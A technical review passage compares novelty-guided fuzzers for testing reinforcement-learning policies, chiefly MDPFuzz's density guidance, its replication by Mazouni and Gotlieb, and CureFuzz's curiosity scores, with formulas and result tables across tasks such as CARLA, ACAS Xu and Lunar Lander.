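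The product is near 0.01 only if the average of the ratios falls within a narrow range. Leaving p(s_0) aside, the product for a run of 100 steps exceeds the threshold of 0.01 if the geometric mean of its ratios is above 0.955. Raising the threshold to 0.1 moves this cut-off to 0.977, and raising it to 1 moves the cut-off to 1. Few runs will have a geometric mean between 0.955 and 1.

This explains why Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were close to either zero or infinity, and that thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 led to similar numbers of failures, with slight differences in ACAS Xu. They concluded that the exact threshold was not critical as long as it separated high values from low ones.

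In longer runs, the product of the ratios can become too small or too large for a computer to represent. Standard double-precision numbers range from about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ to 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Mazouni and Gotlieb allowed up to 1,000 steps in Lunar Lander. At that length, the product becomes zero if the ratios average less than about 0.47, and infinite if they average more than about 2.04. All runs with a density of zero count as equally new, and a run with infinite density can never count as new.

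Updating the mixtures does not solve the problem in these cases. In the example, the update multiplied the density by six, which requires an increase of only 1.8% in each of 100 ratios. A run whose ratios are all 0.5 would need them to rise to about 0.955 before its neighbours counted as familiar. Until then, the fuzzer would keep adding near-copies of it to the pool. In a task where most ratios are above 1, almost nothing counts as new, so MDPFuzz behaves like the unguided fuzzer but also has to compute the density.

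The threshold, an average ratio close to 1, is arbitrary because the ratios depend on the units of measurement. This is a more serious problem than the extreme values, which would be tolerable if they fell on the correct sides of the threshold, since a run with low ratios is still less typical than one with high ratios.

Cart Pole's angle is in radians. Recording it in degrees multiplies every angle by 57.3, which spreads the same probability over a range 57.3 times as wide and so divides the density of each state by 57.3. Every ratio falls by the same factor, so 1.5 becomes 0.026. Over a run of 100 states, the density falls by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁶, so a run that counts as familiar in radians counts as new in degrees. No single threshold can suit tasks as different as driving and balancing a pole unless the tester first puts their measurements on a common scale.

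### Two shortcuts in the original code

The published code does not calculate the formula in the paper. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that it replaces any ratio above 1 with exactly 1:

p(run) = p(s_0) × ∏_{t=0}^{M−2} min(1, p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t)).

They think the cap was meant to keep the values between 0 and 1, as if they were probabilities. The cap prevents the product of the ratios from growing without limit, but it also stops common steps from making up for rare ones. If the ratios in a run alternate between 0.5 and 2, the true product over 100 steps is 1, while the capped product is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Since no step can raise the density under the cap, longer runs tend to look newer. The cap also depends on units. In Cart Pole, the same step could have a ratio above 1 in radians and far below 1 in degrees, so the cap would change the ratio only in radians.

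The code also updates the mixtures with only part of each run. The single-state mixture receives the first state, and the pair mixture receives 10% of the pairs. Pang and colleagues told the replicators that this was a reasonable compromise between speed and accuracy, because the states in a run are correlated. They added that the mixtures were not powerful enough for long sequences and might overestimate the density if updated with whole runs.

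This saves time and lets earlier runs keep their weight for longer, but the two mixtures no longer describe the same states. The single-state mixture describes starting states, yet the formula applies it to every state in the run. In Bipedal Walker, where the state includes speeds, a robot in full stride may be in a state unlike any starting state, and the mixture would give that state a density close to zero. Dividing by that density produces a very large ratio, which the cap reduces to 1. If this happens at most steps, little remains of the product except p(s_0), so the fuzzer measures whether the starting state is new and ignores the rest of the run. It is unknown how often this happened in the original experiments, but the two shortcuts together could remove the information that the density was supposed to add.

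### What a per-step log density would mend

Programs that work with very small probabilities usually add logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The MathWorks' *EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Model (EM GMM)* package, for example, does this because high-dimensional data often produce numbers too small for the computer to represent. For MDPFuzz, one could also divide the sum by the number of states:

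ℓ(run) = (1/M) × [log p(s_0) + Σ_{t=0}^{M−2} (log p(s_t, s_{t+1}) − log p(s_t))].

If we use natural logarithms and ignore p(s_0), a run whose ratios are all 0.5 now scores about −0.69, and one whose ratios are all 1.5 scores about 0.41, whether the runs last 100 steps or 1,000. The scores stay within the range the computer can represent, and runs of different lengths can be compared.

Besides the logarithm, the tester would need a relative threshold, such as keeping the 10% of recent runs with the lowest scores, because for runs of equal length, comparing ℓ with (log τ)/M gives the same result as comparing the product with τ, except where the computer had rounded the product to zero or infinity. Changing units shifts every run's score by the same amount, 4.05 for Cart Pole's angle in degrees, so it would not change their order. The fit of the mixtures may still depend on units through its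 random starting values, which is a reason to rescale each measurement to a standard spread beforehand.

Averaging can also hide a brief unusual event. Suppose a car swerves once in an otherwise ordinary run of 100 steps, and the swerve lowers one ratio from 1 to one in a million. The average log density drops by only 0.14, which might not be enough to stand out. A tester interested in brief near-failures could instead score a run by its few least likely steps. None of these changes would affect the rule that picks stored states by sensitivity, so MDPFuzz might still never mutate a stored initial state that led to an unusual run.

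Mazouni and Gotlieb found that density guidance did not increase the number of failures, but they implemented the formula as printed, without the cap. Their replication is therefore evidence against the product of ratios with a fixed threshold. It does not show how well a per-step log density with a relative threshold would guide the same fuzzer. Kang and colleagues used updated and corrected implementations in their July 2026 comparison.

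## Does density guidance find more failures than the same fuzzer without it?

In 2022, Pang and colleagues reported that density guidance finds far more failures. Mazouni and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 replication. They first repaired and reran the original MDPFuzz code, then wrote their own version. Both times, the unguided fuzzer usually found at least as many failures as the guided one. The exception was CARLA, where the two rounds gave opposite results.

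### The original results

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz three times on each of five policies, for twelve hours each time. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation of the number of failures.

| Policy | Mutated inputs | Failures | Failures per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 161.7 ± 10.4 | 46.5 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,167 | 88.0 ± 7.0 | 27.8 |
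| Bipedal Walker | 6,602 | 124.0 ± 10.0 | 18.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 135.7 ± 12.7 | 0.84 |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 80.7 ± 4.9 | 0.15 |

These yields are hard to interpret because Pang and colleagues did not compare MDPFuzz with random testing. The closest baseline is the two hours of random sampling before each campaign. For the reinforcement-learning policy in CARLA, sampling produced one failure in two hours, whereas fuzzing produced more than 13 an hour. At least half of the sampling runs were used to measure sensitivity, but that explains only a factor of two or three of the difference. The fuzzing loop as a whole therefore seems to have helped, at least if near-copies of the same failure are counted separately, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the loop was responsible.

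With only the reward condition and the same starting seed pool, the fuzzer found far fewer failures than MDPFuzz, which also uses density guidance. In ACAS Xu, the two versions were close for the first four hours. The reward-only version then found almost nothing and soon stopped because it had run out of seeds, while MDPFuzz found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours, roughly a quarter of its total.

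The unguided fuzzer's early stop is strange, because the published pseudo-code only ever adds starting states to the pool, so a fuzzer that follows it cannot run out of them. Whatever the cause, the comparison over the last eight hours is between a running fuzzer and one that had stopped. A tester could have restarted the unguided fuzzer by drawing new random starting states.

Pang and colleagues also plotted the fitted mixtures for the CARLA policy and found that they covered a larger area with density guidance than without it. This is good evidence that the guidance widened the range of runs, as intended. But they used the same kind of mixture to guide the fuzzer and to measure the range of its runs, and a wider range does not necessarily contain more failures.

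### Problems in the published code

Besides the two shortcuts in the density calculation, Mazouni and Gotlieb found several problems that could affect the comparison:

- In Coop Navi, the pool stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The simulator changed the state during the run, so the pool ended up holding final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished the task.
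- Also in Coop Navi, the code calculated the nudged state for the sensitivity measurement but never placed the environment in it. Had the first bug not been there, both runs would have started from the same state and every sensitivity would have been zero.
- In Bipedal Walker, someone had switched off the check that a mutation changes the input. About 20% of mutations left it as it was.
- The unguided fuzzer was missing for every task except Bipedal Walker, and there it still computed all the densities without using them.
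- The settings differed from those in an early version of the paper. In CARLA and ACAS Xu, for example, the density threshold was 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The replicators wrote to the original team with questions. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, the team confirmed the settings in the early version and said it had later changed the code for testing and debugging. The team also confirmed that it had sampled seeds for two hours, but did not explain why the code set a fixed number of seeds instead. The original team does not appear to have published a response to the replication.

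Their answer about the missing baselines matters most for interpreting the 2022 result. They suggested recreating the unguided fuzzer by changing the condition for adding a state to the pool. A fuzzer made this way still spends time computing every density, even though it doesn't use the results. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original ablation worked this way. If so, the unguided fuzzer ran fewer tests than it could have in the same time.

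### Rerunning the repaired code

For the first part of the replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb kept the original code, including its two shortcuts, but restored the confirmed settings and fixed the bugs. They added an unguided fuzzer that computed no densities. Each fuzzer ran three times on each of four tasks, with two hours of sampling and twelve of fuzzing. They doubled both times for CARLA because its runs are slow.

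The unguided fuzzer found more failures in ACAS Xu, Bipedal Walker and the repaired Coop Navi, while MDPFuzz found more in CARLA. In ACAS Xu the unguided fuzzer stayed ahead throughout, and the replicators mention no early stop like the one in 2022. Fixing the mutations in Bipedal Walker did not change the result.

In Coop Navi, MDPFuzz beat the unguided fuzzer, as in the original paper, when the replicators left the bugs in or fixed them only partly. When they fixed both bugs, the unguided fuzzer won. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the bugs were already present in the original experiments. A run that starts from a collision or a finished task ends almost at once, which fits their observation that the repaired version executed less than half as many tests. The 2022 result for Coop Navi is therefore not useful evidence about density guidance in ordinary runs.

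The unguided fuzzer was also much faster. Outside CARLA, it took less than 6 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12. In CARLA, it took 16 hours to run as many as MDPFuzz ran in 24.

The density calculation may be only part of the reason. The density condition also lets more starts into the pool, and each one needs at least one extra run to measure its sensitivity. These extra runs could explain why MDPFuzz lost a third of its time in CARLA, where calculating a density takes much less time than running the policy.

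### Giving each fuzzer 5,000 tests

For the second part, Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote both fuzzers from scratch, following the paper's pseudo-code without the shortcuts. They added random testing and three tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and drop them off. Each method had 5,000 tests, which included the fuzzers' initial sampling. They repeated every experiment five times, or three times in CARLA.

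The unguided fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks. It found 175% more in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA, with little difference in the other five. Both fuzzers beat random testing in every task except Lunar Lander, where all three tied. Searching for lower rewards therefore seems worthwhile, but adding the density condition did not uncover more failures.

The 175% figure is less precise than it looks because the unguided fuzzer's results in ACAS Xu varied widely between repetitions. The budget of 5,000 tests was also short for fast tasks. At the speed of the original experiments, it would last about 22 minutes in ACAS Xu and seven minutes in Coop Navi. Pang and colleagues saw a benefit in ACAS Xu only after four hours, so the 5,000-test experiment could not have detected it. The rerun of the original code lasted twelve hours, but in that experiment the unguided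 fuzzer had the advantage of running faster.

Novelty guidance might still be worthwhile if it found more varied failures, even if it didn't find more of them. To check this, Mazouni and Gotlieb projected the failing inputs onto a plane. In Bipedal Walker, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, the three methods' failures had similar distributions. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found failures over a wide area, while both fuzzers' failures were concentrated in particular clusters. In ACAS Xu, each method seemed to find some failures that the others missed. Such projections can distort inputs with many dimensions, and a CARLA input had 406, but they show no sign that density guidance spread the failures more widely than random testing did.

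### Slower testing or unhelpful guidance?

Density guidance could find fewer failures if it lowers throughput, or if the starts it adds to the pool are no better than the others and so don't raise yield. The three experiments provide different evidence about these explanations.

| Experiment | Budget | Code | Unguided fuzzer's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ablation | 12 hours | Original | Probably the same as MDPFuzz's | MDPFuzz ahead |
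| Rerun | 12 hours, or 24 in CARLA | Original, repaired | 1.5 times MDPFuzz's in CARLA, over twice elsewhere | Unguided ahead in three of four tasks |
| Reimplementation | 5,000 tests | New, as in the paper | Irrelevant | Unguided ahead in two of seven tasks, about level in five |

The rerun measures the combined effect of guidance on speed and on failures found per test. In ACAS Xu, Bipedal Walker and Coop Navi, the unguided fuzzer ran more than twice as many tests, so MDPFuzz needed more than twice as many failures per test to match it. If guidance raised that rate by 50%, MDPFuzz would still find fewer failures in twelve hours. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that the unguided fuzzer led as soon as fuzzing started, but greater speed alone would also produce an early lead. They mark on their plots when the unguided fuzzer had run as many tests as MDPFuzz would run in total, but they give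 no figures for the failures it had found by then.

The 5,000-test experiment removes the effect of speed and is the best evidence that the guidance itself doesn't help. However, it tested the formula as printed, and the original code computed something else. The original ablation may have compared that code with an unguided fuzzer over a fixed number of tests, if it ran the way the replicators suspect, but no other experiment seems to have done so. The 2022 results for ACAS Xu and Bipedal Walker could therefore be genuine for the original code, although the early stop in ACAS Xu makes this less likely.

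The main conflict between the two parts of the replication is on CARLA. In the rerun, MDPFuzz found more failures than the unguided fuzzer with two-thirds as many tests, so it found more than 1.5 times as many failures per test. In the reimplementation, the unguided fuzzer found 33% more failures than MDPFuzz with the same number of tests.

The shortcuts may have helped by reducing the density to a measure of how new the starting state was. In CARLA, where the starting state includes the positions of many vehicles, that measure could guide the fuzzer better than the full formula. The result could also be due to chance, because CARLA is partly random and each fuzzer had only three runs in each experiment. Even with two equally good fuzzers, there is a one in ten chance that all three runs of one beat all three runs of the other. Comparing the two versions on the same CARLA policy, with more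 repetitions, would help decide between these explanations.

The printed formula may also sometimes do harm. Because most densities were close to either zero or infinity, the density condition may accept nearly every start in one task and nearly none in another. If it accepts none, MDPFuzz keeps the same starts as the unguided fuzzer. If it accepts all of them, every mutated start enters the pool, even when its reward is higher than its parent's, and the fuzzer spends many of its tests mutating harmless starts. This would produce the ties in some tasks and losses in others that Mazouni and Gotlieb found. The explanation remains a guess because neither paper reports how many starts entered the pool under each condition, though the count would be easy to record.

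Poor settings are a less likely explanation, because none of the 20 combinations in Mazouni and Gotlieb's parameter study stood out. Smaller values did slightly better in some tasks. The best pairs were eight Gaussians with γ = 0.05 in ACAS Xu, and six with the same γ in CARLA and Coop Navi. These gains were too small and task-dependent to justify density guidance.

### Lunar Lander's clustered failures

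Lunar Lander was the hardest task in the replication, with a failure rate of about 0.5%, and the only one in which neither fuzzer beat random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb first suspected that the failures were spread evenly over the input space. If so, testing one part of the space would not help a fuzzer find failures in another, which would explain the result.

They could check this because the input is only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of the initial push on the spacecraft. With the landscape fixed, they mapped the failures among their four million test starts, which covered pushes between −1,000 and 1,000 in each direction. The failures were clustered, most visibly in the lower right corner of the map. A fuzzer that found this corner and kept mutating starts near it should have easily beaten random testing. The replicators took the tie as a sign that this kind of small-mutation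 search is limited, but they did not determine the cause.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a likely cause. They mapped the total reward in Lunar Lander for a different policy, with pushes of up to 1,500. That policy's failures also lay towards the lower right, but starts near the centre earned low rewards even though the spacecraft landed safely. A fuzzer that keeps tests that lower the reward can therefore drift towards the centre, away from the failures. Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz's tests concentrated near the centre.

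Density guidance ought to help here. Once the fuzzer has seen many runs from the centre, they should no longer count as new, and unfamiliar runs from the edges should enter the pool. The density condition was active in both studies, yet it did not prevent the tie in one or the concentration in the other. One reason may be that the fuzzer picks its next start from the pool by sensitivity alone, so a new and promising start can go unused.

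The tie is only a rough result. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 5,000 random tests produce about 25 failures, and chance typically moves that number up or down by five. Five repetitions would probably have been enough to detect twice as many failures, but they could easily have missed an improvement of 10 or 20%.

### Evidence since the replication

Lin and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with random testing while evaluating their own method, which tries the most difficult situations first. They counted the tests needed to find the first failure and averaged the count over 20 repetitions. Before counting, they gave MDPFuzz a pool of 2,000 random starts from which the policy succeeded. The table's seconds per test are the total time divided by the number of tests.

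| Task | Tests to first failure, MDPFuzz | Tests to first failure, random | Seconds per test, MDPFuzz | Seconds per test, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2,341 | 492 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Lunar Lander | 616 | 533 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| MountainCar | 96 | 2,177 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Humanoid, density off | 1,268 | 1,261 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

In Humanoid, density analysis took about 553 seconds per test. Preparing the 2,000 seeds would have taken more than twelve days, so Lin and colleagues turned density analysis off for that task. MDPFuzz then ran at about the same speed as random testing. In the other three tasks, where density analysis stayed on, MDPFuzz took six to ten times as long per test as random testing. Pang and colleagues claim that density analysis takes constant time, which is true as the number of stored runs grows but not when runs are longer or states have more measurements, and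 Humanoid has both.

Lin and colleagues did not test an unguided fuzzer, so their results cannot isolate the effect of density guidance on finding failures. MDPFuzz did very well in MountainCar, but the failures there lie inside a region of low reward, so the reward condition alone could have led the fuzzer to them.

Cart Pole is more informative because every successful run earns the same reward, so only the density condition distinguishes one from another. MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing to find a failure in Cart Pole. Density therefore did not make up for the missing reward signal, at least with a rule that ignores density when picking the next start. This result is consistent with the replication, in which both fuzzers beat random testing in Cart Pole, because Mazouni and Gotlieb tested a different policy and counted all the failures in 5,000 tests. A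 fuzzer may be slow to find its first failure and then find many others close to it.

The replication found that the density model is slow and doesn't lead to more failures, and recommended the unguided fuzzer instead. Lin and colleagues incorrectly describe it as showing that the density model is effective but slow. Kang and colleagues describe it correctly and cite it as their reason for using an updated version of MDPFuzz in their July 2026 comparison, so density guidance may not have contributed to the high failure counts they report for MDPFuzz.

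## How does curiosity-driven fuzzing measure novelty, and what did it find?

CureFuzz, which He and colleagues presented in April 2024, keeps MDPFuzz's general loop but replaces the density model with two small neural networks. These give each state a curiosity score, which is high for states unlike those in earlier runs. Unlike MDPFuzz's density, the score also affects which stored input the fuzzer mutates next. CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz on all five policies that He and colleagues tested. It found far fewer failures when they removed the curiosity score.

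### Two networks, one of them frozen

The score comes from research on training policies. In games where rewards are rare, a policy may never earn one by chance, so some training methods pay it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a cheap way to calculate such a bonus with two networks:

- The target network has random weights that never change. It turns a state into a short list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same state always produces the same ones.
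- The predictor network starts with different weights. Training adjusts them so that its output matches the target's on the states seen so far.

The novelty of a state *s* is the squared difference between the two outputs:

E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

Suppose the target turns an upright Cart Pole state into (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor, after some training, gives (0.7, −0.1). The error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For a state with the cart far off centre, which the predictor hasn't been trained on, the target might give (−1.2, 0.5) and the predictor (0.1, 0.2), an error of 1.78. More training on such states would shrink that error too.

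The method relies on the predictor being accurate only near its training data. In principle, a perfect training procedure could make it copy the target everywhere, and then no state would seem new. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training the predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measuring its error on unseen images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the predictor did not learn to copy the target on every input.

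The scale of the inputs matters because the target's weights are frozen and cannot adapt to it. Burda and colleagues say that rescaling the observations is crucial. They subtract each measurement's running average, divide by its standard deviation, and limit the result to between −5 and 5. The description of CureFuzz by He and colleagues mentions no such step, although their code may include one. Without rescaling, the measurement with the largest numbers could dominate the score, so the choice of units would matter, as it does for MDPFuzz's density.

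### Why the score is not a forecast of the next state

In the equation and pseudo-code of He and colleagues' paper, CureFuzz gives the same state to two networks and uses the difference between their outputs as the error that signals novelty. Neither network predicts the simulator's next state. The paper's introduction instead describes CureFuzz the way curiosity is often described, as a model that predicts what will happen next and treats a wrong prediction as a sign of novelty.

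A model that predicts the next state will keep making errors wherever the outcome is random, however often it has seen the situation. Burda and colleagues illustrate this with a television showing static, which a policy rewarded for such errors would watch forever. The target network is deterministic, so the predictor can learn its output even for a state that leads to random outcomes.

Burda and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction in six video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, policies trained with the fixed-target bonus scored 8,152 on average, compared with 400 for a bonus based on forecasting the next observation and 2,497 for no bonus. The policy trained with the forecasting bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, which made it impossible to predict whether one more step would cross the boundary. In three of the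 six games, the two bonuses performed about equally well.

A novelty score based on forecasts could have favoured any CARLA start near a busy intersection, because the other cars there turn at random. The fixed target avoids this problem, but the score doesn't depend on the order of states, so a run that visits familiar states in an unfamiliar order gets a low error at every state. MDPFuzz's density is based on pairs of consecutive states, so it could in principle detect the unfamiliar order.

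An observation by Burda and colleagues suggests that searching for novelty could help find failures. Once a policy had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing near dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suspect that such states remain novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the policy's experience. Near-failures of a well-trained policy should also be rare, but so are many harmless situations. A fuzzer also cannot steer the policy towards the dangerous ones, because it controls only how each run starts.

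### From the score of a state to the score of a run

CureFuzz runs the policy from a mutated start and averages the error over every state in the run. This score has the same advantages that an averaged log density has over MDPFuzz's product. It also has the same weakness, because a brief near-collision barely changes the average.

The fuzzer trains the predictor on every run, including those that fail. It then follows MDPFuzz's rules for keeping inputs, except that a run counts as new if its curiosity score exceeds a fixed threshold, whose value He and colleagues do not give. Prediction errors tend to fall as training continues, so the threshold becomes harder to exceed during a campaign. Starts that would have counted as new in the first hour may not in the tenth, even in areas that the fuzzer has hardly explored.

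*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also tries to make the bonus more consistent in the original setting. It draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which also lets researchers analyse how the bonus shrinks.

### How CureFuzz picks the next input

Where MDPFuzz uses sensitivity as the energy of a stored input, CureFuzz uses a sum of three parts:

energy = exp(−αr) + exp(βi) + γr′.

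Here *r* is the total reward of the run, *i* is its curiosity score, and *r*′ is what He and colleagues call robustness. The factors α, β and γ set the weight of each part. As in MDPFuzz, the fuzzer picks inputs in proportion to their energy.

To calculate robustness, the fuzzer slightly changes the starting state, runs the policy again, and measures the distance between the final states of the two runs. A large value means that the small change affected the outcome a lot, so the name is misleading. Unlike MDPFuzz's sensitivity, robustness can be above zero for two Cart Pole runs that both score 500, if one ends with the cart in the centre and the other near the edge.

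With all three factors set to 1, two stored inputs would compare as follows.

| | Reward *r* | Curiosity *i* | Robustness *r*′ | exp(−r) | exp(i) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 1.69 |
| Input B | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 2.72 | 3.35 |

If the pool held only these two, the fuzzer would pick B 66.5% of the time. B's higher reward lowers its chance of being picked, but its higher curiosity score outweighs that.

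Larger rewards would make the first term negligible. Suppose two driving starts earn 100 and 400. With α = 1, their reward terms are about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴, while the curiosity term is never below 1, so the reward term would not make the fuzzer more likely to pick the start on which the policy did badly. With α = 0.01, the terms would be 0.37 and 0.02, a large enough difference to affect the choice. Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. With α = 1, a total reward of −10 gives a term of about 22,000, and the fuzzer would pick that input almost every time. The factors therefore have to suit the rewards of each task, but the paper does not state the values used.

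CureFuzz's pseudo-code calculates a curiosity score once, right after each run, and never updates the scores of stored inputs. The predictor is least accurate at the beginning, so early inputs get high scores even if they are ordinary. If the fuzzer keeps those scores, it will keep favouring old inputs over later, more unusual ones. Burda and colleagues faced a similar drift in scale and divided the bonus by a running estimate of its spread. CureFuzz also has no rule that lowers an input's energy after many mutations, so an input that has produced a dozen similar failures is as likely to be chosen as before.

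### Failures found in twelve hours

He and colleagues tested CureFuzz on the same five policies as Pang and colleagues. They spent two hours filling the seed pool (one hour for ACAS Xu and half an hour for Coop Navi) and twelve hours fuzzing, and repeated each experiment five times. They compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and G-Model, which uses a generative model to produce unusual starts and judges novelty by the final state of a run. The table gives the average number of failures, and its last column shows CureFuzz without the curiosity score.

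| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46.25 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 52.6 |
| Bipedal Walker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52.4 | 185.4 | 85 | 28.8 |

CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz, from 46% more in ACAS Xu to more than five times as many in Bipedal Walker. It also beat G-Model on every policy except Coop Navi's, where G-Model found more than twice as many failures. A plot of the agents' positions in the failing starts shows G-Model's near the edge of the permitted area and CureFuzz's more spread out. G-Model seems to have found a productive region and stayed there. That is a good strategy for finding as many failures as possible, and a search for novelty can find fewer because it moves on.

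An average of 46.25 cannot come from five whole numbers, which is a minor inconsistency in the figures. This average and a few others in the paper would fit four runs.

### Are the failures more varied?

He and colleagues measured variety by dividing each dimension of the state space into 5, 10 or 100 bins, forming a grid. They defined coverage as the share of cells a fuzzer reached, and distinct failures as the number of cells containing failures. CureFuzz had the highest coverage in nearly every comparison. With 10 bins, it covered 3.4% of the grid for the reinforcement-learning policy in CARLA, compared with 1.6% for G-Model and 1.3% for MDPFuzz. For the imitation-learning policy, it tied with G-Model at 1.6%.

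With fine grids and many dimensions, coverage depends more on how fast a fuzzer runs tests than on how varied the tests are. A Coop Navi input has 12 numbers, so if the grid covers all of them, 100 bins per number produce 10²⁴ cells. MDPFuzz's reported coverage of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ is then about 500,000 cells, close to the 531,200 inputs that Pang and colleagues tested in twelve hours. Almost every test falls in its own cell, so CureFuzz's doubled coverage may only mean that it ran twice as many tests.

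The count of distinct failures has the same weakness in two tasks. In Coop Navi, nearly every CureFuzz failure falls in its own cell. In Bipedal Walker, where He and colleagues compared sequences of ground types instead, the number of distinct failures equals the total for every method. The counts for the other three policies are more informative.

| Policy | MDPFuzz, 5 bins | CureFuzz, 5 bins | MDPFuzz, 100 bins | CureFuzz, 100 bins | Without curiosity, 100 bins |
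|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 10.0 | 29.8 | 89.4 | 26.6 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 9.0 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 23.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 8.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 | 7.8 |

In CARLA, the two fuzzers' failures occupied about the same number of cells on a coarse grid, and CureFuzz's occupied more only on finer grids. CureFuzz therefore seems to have found more variations within broadly similar regions, rather than failures in many new ones. In ACAS Xu, its failures occupied more cells on the coarse grid as well.

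Without curiosity, CureFuzz found fewer than half as many failures in CARLA as it did with curiosity, but they were still about as varied as MDPFuzz's. For the imitation-learning policy, CureFuzz without curiosity found 52.6 failures across 23.8 cells, compared with 86 across 21.6 for MDPFuzz. Some of CureFuzz's variety must therefore come from another part of the method, possibly the robustness score, which favours inputs whose runs can end in very different states.

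### How much of the gain is speed?

CureFuzz takes 0.005 to 0.011 seconds per input, excluding the time to run the policy, while MDPFuzz takes up to a second. The CureFuzz paper gives the average saving as 81.8%, but that is the smallest of its five figures, and their average is 95%.

Pang and colleagues' twelve-hour test counts can be used to estimate roughly how many more tests this saving would permit, by replacing MDPFuzz's analysis time per input with CureFuzz's and keeping everything else the same.

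| Policy | Estimated increase in tests | Increase in failures over MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 1.07 times | 2.5 times |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 1.08 times | 2.1 times |
| Bipedal Walker | 1.2 times | 5.2 times |
| Coop Navi | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| ACAS Xu | about 6 times | 1.5 times |

Speed explains very little of the gain in CARLA and Bipedal Walker, so CureFuzz must have had a higher yield there. In Coop Navi, speed could explain nearly all of the gain. In ACAS Xu, CureFuzz may have had a lower yield than MDPFuzz and made up for it by running many more tests.

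The reported times also depend on how the code trains the predictor. The pseudo-code updates it after every state. For a 300-step Bipedal Walker run, that would allow only 37 microseconds per update. That is implausibly fast, so the code probably trains on many states at once. In their July 2026 comparison, Kang and colleagues found CureFuzz much slower than MDPFuzz in the simpler tasks and attributed this to training the predictor.

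### Removing curiosity

Comparing the full fuzzer with a version without curiosity gives the best evidence that the novelty signal itself helps, because both versions share the same mutations, oracle and simulator. The full version found 1.8 to 6.4 times as many failures, with the smallest gain in Bipedal Walker and the largest for CARLA's reinforcement-learning policy. In hour-by-hour plots by He and colleagues, the full version's median run stayed ahead throughout.

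However, the version without curiosity seems unusually weak. It works much like MDPFuzz without density guidance, looking for lower rewards and for inputs whose outcomes are easy to change, but it found fewer failures than full MDPFuzz on four of the five policies. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's 5,000-test experiment, MDPFuzz without density guidance found at least as many failures as full MDPFuzz in every task. This difference suggests that either curiosity is very useful or removing it damaged something else.

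Judging by the energy formula, the curiosity term may help by spreading the fuzzer's choices more evenly, even when it contains no information about novelty. Suppose large rewards have made the reward term negligible, and two inputs have robustness scores of 0.1 and 0.5. If both have zero curiosity, the curiosity term still adds 1 to each energy, giving 1.1 and 1.5, and the fuzzer picks the second input 58% of the time. Without the curiosity term, the energies are 0.1 and 0.5, and it picks the second 83% of the time. The fuzzer may then spend most of its time on a few inputs.

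In Coop Navi, the version without curiosity reached only about a tenth as many cells as the full version, which would fit this explanation. But the paper does not say whether the experiment dropped the term or set curiosity to zero, which would have left a constant of 1.

Removing curiosity also removes one of the two criteria for adding inputs to the seed pool, so the pool grows more slowly. A fairer control would keep the formula and the pool rule but shuffle the curiosity scores among runs. The fuzzer would then admit about as many inputs and spread its choices about as evenly, but the scores would no longer indicate which runs were new. If the full version still performed better, the novelty information would be the reason.

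CureFuzz's other changes also contributed to its results on Bipedal Walker. Without curiosity, it still found 367 failures there, compared with MDPFuzz's 126. That lead of 241 failures is about 45% of the full version's lead.

Curiosity increased both coverage and failures in every task, but wider coverage alone does not seem to predict more failures. For CARLA's reinforcement-learning policy, the version of the fuzzer without curiosity covered about 0.004% of the finest grid and MDPFuzz about 0.003%, yet MDPFuzz found more than twice as many failures.

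### Which MDPFuzz did CureFuzz beat?

He and colleagues took MDPFuzz and the mutation code from Pang and colleagues' official package but did not name the version. The study's published code, soarsmu's *CureFuzz*, also builds on that package, according to its notes. Pang (2022) archived version 0.0.1 as *Qi-Pang/MDPFuzz* on 30 April 2022, but it is unclear whether He and colleagues used this version or a later one.

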